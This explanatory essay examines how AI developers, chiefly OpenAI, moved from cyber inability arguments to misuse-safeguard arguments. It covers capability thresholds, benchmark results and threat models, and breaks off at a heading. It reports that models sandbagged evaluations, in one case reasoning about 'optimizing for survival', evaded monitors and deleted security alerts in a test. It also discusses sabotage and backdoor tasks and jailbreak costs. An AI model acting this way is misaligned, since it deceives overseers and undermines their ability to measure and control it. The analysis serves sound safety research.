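# How AI developers moved from cyber inability arguments to misuse-safeguard arguments

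## Inability arguments and safeguard arguments: what each claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for one specific application in one specific operating environment. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and fields including aerospace, car making and health care now use it. Engineers in these industries start the safety case when development begins and keep it current until the system goes out of service.

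Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They hope safety cases can support decisions such as whether to release a model that might help people break into computer systems. A developer can defend such a release with an inability argument, the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, whoever uses it. Or the developer can make a misuse-safeguard argument, the claim that the model could help attackers but barriers around it keep the risk acceptable.

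Developers relied on inability arguments for as long as they could. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to change soon, and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), forecast that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". By August 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that models were starting to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a paper from the same month on a related problem, says that inability arguments will probably no longer work for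 the most capable systems.

### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types. Each is meant to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some acceptable level (the paper's example is 0.1%).

Clymer and colleagues use "inability" to mean that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the model may be more capable, but measures around it prevent a catastrophe. For example, it could perhaps develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access, but monitoring prevents this. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could do great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. Deference is the most distant of the four, and involves humans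 accepting the word of AI advisers who are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the types in this order as models grew more powerful.

The misuse-safeguard argument combines two of the four types, control and trustworthiness, because some barriers stand outside the model and others come from its training. Monitoring belongs to control, while Clymer and colleagues list robustness to jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) as an example of trustworthy behaviour. For an outside barrier, the developer assumes that some users will try their best available strategy, and uses red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. For trained behaviour, the developer must also show that what evaluators saw in tests will continue in use, which is hard if users together put more effort into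 finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

### The cyber inability argument

The fullest public statement of the inability argument for hacking is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down by risk model, each consisting of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer picks the easiest such scenarios, reasoning that a model which cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. Test tasks represent each scenario. Most are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer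 runs the model on these tasks, alone or with human help, and argues from the results that the model is too weak to raise an attacker to the next level of skill. The argument holds only if the tasks represent real attacks and the testing brought out what the model can do.

The template measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other tools available. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", specific ways in which a claim could lack support. They treat entirely new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can design a test task for an attack that nobody has imagined. For those attacks, they rely instead on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the case.

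The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which co-wrote the template, regards it as a spelled-out version of what developers already argue whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* also warns that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the level at which a model would count as dangerous, because doubts about the tests and about where that level lies begin to matter.

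Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of safety cases for AI, which is that developers too often argue that a system is safe because they tested it before release and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. The criticism applies equally to inability arguments and to safeguard arguments that consist of a failed search for jailbreaks.

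### The misuse-safeguard argument

A developer who makes a misuse-safeguard argument concedes the ability and has to account for what stands between it and an attacker. OpenAI lists three claims that can support such an argument:

- **Robustness.** Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring.** If the model does help, automated and human monitors stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
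- **Trust-based access.** The people who receive access will not use it to cause severe harm.

Developers support these claims with several kinds of safeguards. A classifier is an automated system that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks prohibited ones. Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning users based on what they do over time. Trusted access, the usual name for OpenAI's third claim put into practice, means giving the riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

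Trusted access matters in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. A company's security team and an intruder look for the same vulnerabilities, one to repair them and the other to get in, and their requests to a model can be identical. A classifier that sees only the text will therefore block some defenders or let some attackers through. To make fewer of these errors, the developer needs information about the user.

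Safeguards vary greatly in how well they work in practice. FAR.AI's researchers measured what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, for different models and subject areas. They found that some safeguards were hardened, while others could be broken quickly and cheaply. An attacker stopped by one company can therefore try another company's model.

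OpenAI compiles its argument in a Safeguards Report, which should set out how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route to harm, how effective those safeguards are, and what risk remains with all of them in place (the residual risk). An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, assesses whether they do, and then the leadership decides.

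### How far each conclusion reaches

If a model cannot find exploitable flaws in well-defended software, a criminal cannot get any from it, whether he asks directly, uses a jailbreak, or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs them on his own machines. This conclusion does not depend on anything about the user.

A safeard conclusion holds only for named users, a named configuration and a limited time. A classifier on the developer's servers cannot block misuse of a stolen copy running elsewhere. A customer allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose) may remove its refusals. A jailbreak unknown at the time of the assessment may be posted on a public forum a month later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such conditions as premises in its sample control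 argument: the system is capable of serious harm but restricted from using that capability, nobody will modify it to lift the restriction, and nobody will steal its weights. If any of these premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the classifier performs as it did in testing.

The safeguard argument still contains an inability claim, but about different parties. In Clymer and colleagues' structure for control arguments, the developer must show that users and AI systems are incapable of evading the control measures. The developer therefore has to estimate the skill of attackers, who can improve while the model stays the same. AISI adds that an argument from misuse safeguards will also need to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A model that could disable its own monitoring would undermine the safeguards.

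An inability conclusion needs strong evidence to apply so widely, however. Clymer and colleagues require that the model fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that it remain incapable as it learns or changes while in use. OpenAI matches its testing to the access it expects users to have, so it would, for example, fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to release. That is a reasonable way to limit testing, but a developer who skips fine-tuning has shown inability only for people who cannot retrain the model, which excludes anyone who steals the weights. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work) may bring out more.

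### Why a refusal is not an inability

Inability and safeguard arguments are easy to confuse when the barrier is inside the model. Lee and colleagues, whose survey covers 112 studies, describe an "intrinsic" argument, in which a system's internal behaviour limits the risk. Their example opens with the claim that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". They support this by saying that safety training makes the model refuse to produce disallowed instructions "across tested scenarios".

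This support is not enough to establish the claim. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. The refusal shows only how the model responded to the prompts that the testers tried, not how it would respond to a new jailbreak. Modification, which the claim expressly covers, could remove the refusals altogether. Lee and colleagues distinguish trained refusals from filters and other software around the model, which they count as control. That distinction is useful to anyone deciding how to test a barrier, but both are safeguards. Goemans and colleagues correctly define inability as the lack of a capability "even absent any safeguards".

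Capability testing follows the same rule. To estimate what an attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which it may have to prepare separately. A low score from the ordinary version could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it refused the task.

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the risk that a model covertly pursues aims of its own. DeepMind presented it as an inability case, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* concludes that it was arguably a control case because it included assumptions about human oversight. The difference matters to a company that builds the model into its own product. An inability case would still hold there, but a control case would hold only if the company reproduced the oversight.

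### The High and Critical thresholds

A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which a developer commits to applying stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Both relate to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A zero-day exploit, a term used below, is a method of attack that uses a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it.

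| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by doing the same for "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | With tools, the model can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given only "a high level desired goal" |
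| Risk | A significant increase in existing routes to severe harm | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| What OpenAI must do | Apply misuse safeguards before external release, security controls, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Apply safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what would be sufficient |

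Once a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI can no longer justify releasing it by arguing that it lacks the capability, and needs a safeguard argument instead. If the model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI needs that argument during development, before it considers a release.

Neither definition contains a test score, and phrases such as "reasonably hardened" leave room for judgement. Developers therefore set canary thresholds, which are scores on specific tests. If a model crosses one, they can no longer rule out that it has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI calls these "indicative thresholds". Crossing one does not establish that the model has reached the capability threshold, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs other evidence and can ask for deeper study.

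### November 2025 to November 2026

- **November 2025.** OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, against 27% for GPT-5 in August, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).
- **December 2025.** OpenAI announces that it is planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.
- **March 2026.** OpenAI releases its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, as it states in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The approach builds on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from the month before.
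- **7 August 2026.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model then still in development. It had assessed its earlier models at High.
- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in part of its training and calls for an approach that extends beyond the existing framework, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
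- **29 September 2026.** In guidelines for training, OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.
- **18 November 2026.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out layers of protection for research, internal use and external release, with safeguards against misuse at the last of these stages.

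## Deciding when an inability claim no longer holds

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI released three models in its Codex line, which it designs for long programming tasks. It judged the first two to be below High in cybersecurity and treated the third as High.

In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), the safety document issued with the model on 19 November, OpenAI called the model very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, and expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI repeated both the verdict and the forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). When GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that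 level out.

### The three canary tests

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits that work in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It uses one test for each skill.

| Test | Skill | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
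| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Public competition challenges at professional level, each requiring at least two linked steps | Whether the model solves the challenge at least once in 12 tries |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Real flaws in web applications, which the model must find and exploit without a description of the flaw or the source code | Average success of a single try, with three tries per challenge |
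| Cyber Range | End-to-end operations | Multi-step intrusions in an emulated network | A pass for one success in 16 trials |

Each test has a canary threshold, and OpenAI regards excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If a model fails any of them, it is not High, and its developer can keep the inability argument. Passing all three removes the developer's grounds for claiming inability but does not prove that the model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. Capture-the-flag exercises follow paths scripted in advance. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws have less widespread effects than flaws in operating systems. Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and its networks are less cluttered than real ones.

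Inferring inability from a failed test assumes that the score reflects the best the model can do and that nobody could cause severe harm without the skill being tested. OpenAI bases the second assumption on past incidents, which future attacks may not resemble. After reviewing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and asked the company to explore whether it should assess routes to harm beyond the two in its definition of High.

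The consistency requirement shows why the second assumption matters. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High partly because even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are "incompatible with the type of scaled cyber operations" that define the level. This is plausible for an intruder in a monitored network, where any mistake may raise an alarm, but less so for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on his own machine, where a failed attempt uses only time and computing power. A low CVE-Bench score is therefore better evidence that a model is incapable of the first kind of attack than of the second.

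### What changed between December and February

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, so that test cannot explain why OpenAI classified the two models differently. On CVE-Bench, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three of 102 attempts. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by chance. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex's consistency insufficient in December, and if it applied the same pass mark in February, that mark lies between 87% and 90%.

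The difference on Cyber Range was larger. OpenAI reported combined pass rates of 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking (a general-purpose model), 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The first three rates are lower than those OpenAI published for the same models in December because it had since added four scenarios to the original eleven. The table gives the number of scenarios solved in each set.

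| Model | OpenAI's judgement | Original 11 scenarios | All 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Below High | 7 (64%) | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

The 47% figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking includes the four new scenarios as failures, although OpenAI lists no result for the model on any of them. Of the original eleven scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

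The model's performance in individual scenarios is stronger evidence of progress than the totals. In a new scenario called Binary Exploitation, the model has to realise that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functions without the source code, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models managed this only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. It was also the first model to complete a scenario in which the attacker must control a compromised machine over an unreliable connection, which takes long stretches of probing and waiting.

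GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios:

- **CA/DNS Hijacking.** The model must forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic in order to steal a key.
- **EDR Evasion.** The model must learn a network's detection rules and avoid setting them off.
- **Leaked Token.** The model must work its way through insecure services, including a messaging service, and collect data with valid credentials.

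Two of these failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. GPT-5.2-Codex had solved Leaked Token in December by a route that the designers did not intend. OpenAI then closed the route, so GPT-5.3-Codex faced a harder version. (The text of the February system card credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the earlier success, but the card's own table and the December addendum both credit GPT-5.2-Codex.)

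In EDR Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex at first triggered so many alerts that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It kept searching, found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. OpenAI describes this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". OpenAI then fixed the oversight that allowed it, the model failed, and the scenario counts as a failure. The fix makes sense for measuring the intended skill, but the first result matters more for an inability argument, because real networks can also have keys in their log files.

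### Whether OpenAI could still have argued inability

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive cyber abilities of AI models, supplied the best evidence that the inability claim still held. Its CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, keep to constraints and recover when something goes wrong. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor the later GPT-5.3-Codex solved any of the challenges.

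Irregular's narrower exercises did not show a general advance either. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% in simulated network attacks, 72% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% in evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, averaged 100%, 80% and 53%. It was also unclear whether the models' methods would work against a real defence. In December, Axios had quoted Matin, an interviewee who thought brute-force attacks that rely on long running times would "be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment.

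An inability argument based on this material would have covered only half of the definition of High. A model is High if it automates either complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. CyScenarioBench tests the first condition. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evidence against inability on the second. Its specialists used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software, and saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

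OpenAI had also chosen its three tests before it saw the results. A developer can nearly always find some test that a model fails, so one that adds necessary tests after seeing the results can postpone safeguards indefinitely. OpenAI could have done this by making CyScenarioBench a fourth necessary test once the model had passed the others, but the CyScenarioBench result would not have supported an inability argument for long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved six of the ten challenges at least once.

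OpenAI's precautionary safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took several teams months to prepare, and the company accepted that they would sometimes block harmless use. The burden on users grew with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that the cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this could create friction for benign users. Those users include defenders, who lose time when a model refuses to help them examine their own systems.

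At the High level, these drawbacks are still easier to accept than the risk of underestimating a model. Wrongly treating a model as High inconveniences customers, but OpenAI can relax the safeguards later, whereas wrongly treating it as below High may give attackers a powerful tool before adequate barriers exist. Precaution does make the label less informative, because "treated as High" covers both models that have the ability and models that merely passed every test OpenAI had. Readers therefore have to look at the evidence behind the label to judge how dangerous a model is.

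### What a failed test proves

A "fail" on Cyber Range means that the model did not succeed in any of 16 trials. Take CA/DNS Hijacking, and suppose that GPT-5.3-Codex has some fixed probability *p* of completing it in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it fails all of them is (1 − *p*)^16. To find the largest *p* that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%:

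(1 − *p*)^16 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A model that fails all 16 trials could still have a success rate of up to about 17% per trial. At that rate, an attacker would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 16 trials 44% of the time, and the test would then miss its ability.

Lowering the upper limit takes many more trials. A developer needs 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%, and 299 for 1%. How low it should be depends on what the attacker spends and risks on each attempt. Irregular calculated that GPT-5.2-Codex cost $32.80 in usage charges per success in its simulated network attacks, as OpenAI reported in December, so money alone would not stop many criminals from trying again. Detection might stop them in a live network, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and a success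 rate of 17% could then be of little use. But an attacker working on his own copy of the software can repeat the attempt until it succeeds.

A pass gives an equally imprecise estimate of reliability. At the same confidence level, one success in 16 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.3%. Cyber Range shows which attacks a model can carry out at all, and OpenAI needs CVE-Bench to measure how often the model succeeds.

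The 17% bound also accounts only for chance. All 16 trials use the same model and setup, so poor instructions, or software that cuts the model off too early, would affect all of them. Running another 300 trials in that setup would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show what the model could do in a better one. For CyScenarioBench, OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts per challenge, so a reader cannot calculate even this bound from the score of zero.

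### Tests that underestimate the model

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much can depend on it. OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, a technique that lets it carry on coherently after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI allowed it up to ten windows and found that it performed much better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and found no improvement over GPT-5, which was three months older:

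| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular based an inability claim on these results. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and it saw no evidence that the model could automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular used different tasks, so compaction may not explain the whole difference between their findings. OpenAI nonetheless acknowledged that fuller use of compaction could have produced higher scores, and the Safety Advisory Group asked the company to keep ensuring that outside testers elicit its models properly.

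The same model's scores can also change between rounds of testing. In December, Irregular measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 79% on simulated network attacks. When it retested the model for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex, the score was 68%, though the selection of challenges may have differed. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes stopped before it had solved a challenge, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and Irregular restarted it to make it continue. Without the restarts, its measured ability might have been lower. To avoid a similar underestimate, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

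A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The finding does not concern the cyber tests, but it counts against inability arguments in general, because a model can fake a failure, which makes a failed test weaker evidence about its ability than a working exploit.

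Apollo also warned that the model's gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", referring to sabotage of AI research, such as hiding a backdoor in another model while training it. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks when testers counted the best of ten tries, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and sandboxed, and the model was explicitly told to commit sabotage. The results show that the model can carry out the technical steps, but not that it could hide them from a company watching for them. They also do not measure how much the model would help a criminal break into a network.

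### The same tasks for two developers' models

High and Critical are OpenAI's own thresholds, so its classifications cannot be used to compare its models with those of other companies. That comparison requires giving the models the same tasks, as AISI did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*, an unsigned news summary, reports that AISI used 95 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering. On the expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Even if all 95 challenges had been at expert level, the gap would be fewer than three challenges, so the test gives little reason to rank one model above the other.

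GPT-5.5 also decoded a compiled program in less than 11 minutes, without human help, for $1.73. At that price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

The two models had similar scores, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5. The test has the usual limits of capture-the-flag exercises and does not show that either model could run a whole cyber operation.

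### From "cannot rule out" to "meets" at the Critical level

After OpenAI gave up the inability argument at the High level, it used the same kind of argument at the next level, Critical. In July 2026 it treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. It reasoned that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets.

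Less than a month later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It cited expert assessments and preliminary evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI had taken the same precautionary step with GPT-5.3-Codex, but this time the step was more burdensome because Critical requires safeguards during development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

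On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after more tests it believed Astra "meets" the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave details two days later. By then, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind the February decision, its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

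ExploitBench, one of the replacements, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore put together a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol did. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

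The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra an objective, the source code, working builds and common research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research, because OpenAI was testing whether Astra could do the work alone.

- **Browser.** After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious code. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took it another 12 hours.
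- **Operating system.** Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened system and developed an attack that took it from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

These tests support a different kind of conclusion from the one in February. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed tests that any High model would pass, which left open whether it was High. Astra produced zero-day exploits for hardened systems without human involvement, which is much of what the Critical definition describes. Weak elicitation or sandbagging cannot account for a working exploit. A tester still has to check that the target was realistic and that nobody helped, and the incomplete browser build shows why the first check is necessary.

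However, the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system, which it did not name because the flaws might still be unpatched.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The browser attack, for example, worked with the content sandbox switched off. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. On CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero in February, Astra's average success rate was 59%. Evading detection was the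 one skill that hardly improved, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

Irregular's failures do not disprove OpenAI's successes, since the two used different targets and configurations. They do make it debatable whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems, and a developer determined to keep the inability argument could have argued that it cannot. OpenAI's more cautious reading is reasonable because Astra had already broken into the current release of a hardened browser on its own. But that reading led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to warn customers that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly connected to cybersecurity.

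Developers can still make narrower inability claims about Astra, for instance that it cannot solve Irregular's hardest challenges, but such claims are harder to defend than they used to be. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag in evaluations without being detected. These adversarial tests do not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but a developer relying on a low score now needs some way other than reading the model's reasoning to show that the model was trying.

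## Defining what the safeguards must stop

Once OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it needed safeguards and had to define what they should block. Its test results showed that the model could break into simulated networks, but OpenAI could not learn from them who would misuse the ability, which attacks would cause severe harm, or how the model should respond when someone asks it to look for flaws in a program.

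A developer has to define what its safeguards must stop before it can test any of them. It needs a threat model, which describes the attackers it is worried about and how they could cause harm. It also needs a line between uses the safeguards should allow and uses they should block. Without that line, it cannot calculate a classifier's error rate, because it cannot tell which decisions were errors.

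### Choosing attackers and scenarios

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidance on threat models in its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among these companies. Developers typically start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They identify these outcomes by consulting experts and studying past disasters like NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017. For each outcome, they write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the vulnerability, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that are hardest for attackers, and concentrate their safeguards there.

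The companies have largely settled on two scenarios: a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out an attack from start to finish on its own. Their frameworks generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although Microsoft's highest threshold also covers help to a "well-resourced and expert actor" who attacks hardened targets. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but accepts that they could do the most harm.

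Excluding experts leaves a serious gap. A few attacks cause a disproportionate share of cyber damage, and the risk often lies with a small number of very capable attackers, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Irregular. If this is right, a developer could show that its safeguards stop novices and still leave much of the expected damage unaddressed. Experts are also likely to be better at getting past the safeguards.

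The companies also have not agreed on how to add up uplift across users. A model might help thousands of novices a little, or one group a great deal, and a threshold written for one of these cases may miss the other.

### OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI limited its threat model to what it calls frontier cyber operations. These are sustained campaigns that combine several capabilities for purposes such as espionage, coercion, disruption or large-scale financial gain. The attackers often build their own tools and infrastructure and adapt as they go. A model would help them by reducing the people, time or money a campaign takes.

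OpenAI puts phishing, password theft, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware in a separate category, "conventional cyber abuse". Its usage policies still prohibit them, but OpenAI does not claim in its safeguard argument to keep them rare. The separation follows from its definition of severe harm, which requires far more damage than one phishing email can cause. It is less convincing for many small crimes taken together. Meta's framework, for instance, covers widespread economic damage from scams.

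OpenAI also concluded that the best way to assess this risk is to look at whole campaigns rather than single actions. That makes the line harder to apply, because a model answers one request at a time and an attacker can split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI therefore checks individual messages and also adds up the risk from each account over time.

### OpenAI's three classes

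OpenAI derived three main classes of request from the threat model. It uses them to train the model, run its automated monitoring and choose accounts for human review, so a poorly defined class affects all three safeguards.

| Class | What it covers | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack if someone misused it | The model helps fully |
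| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, or the use of attack tools on hardened systems, without data theft, malware deployment or destruction | The model helps as far as it can without giving high-risk information. Users who often need more must verify their identity |
| Harmful actions | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or data, or chaining exploits together | The model refuses or gives a safe partial answer |

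The system card is inconsistent about high-risk dual use. OpenAI describes the model in one place as trained "to complete dual-use requests" and in another as withholding high-risk information. OpenAI also gives logged-in users the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. These statements may refer to different safeguards or levels of access, but anyone judging the argument still needs to know what an ordinary logged-in user is supposed to get. Otherwise, a detailed answer to a high-risk request could be either intended behavior or a safeguard failure.

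### Anthropic's four classes

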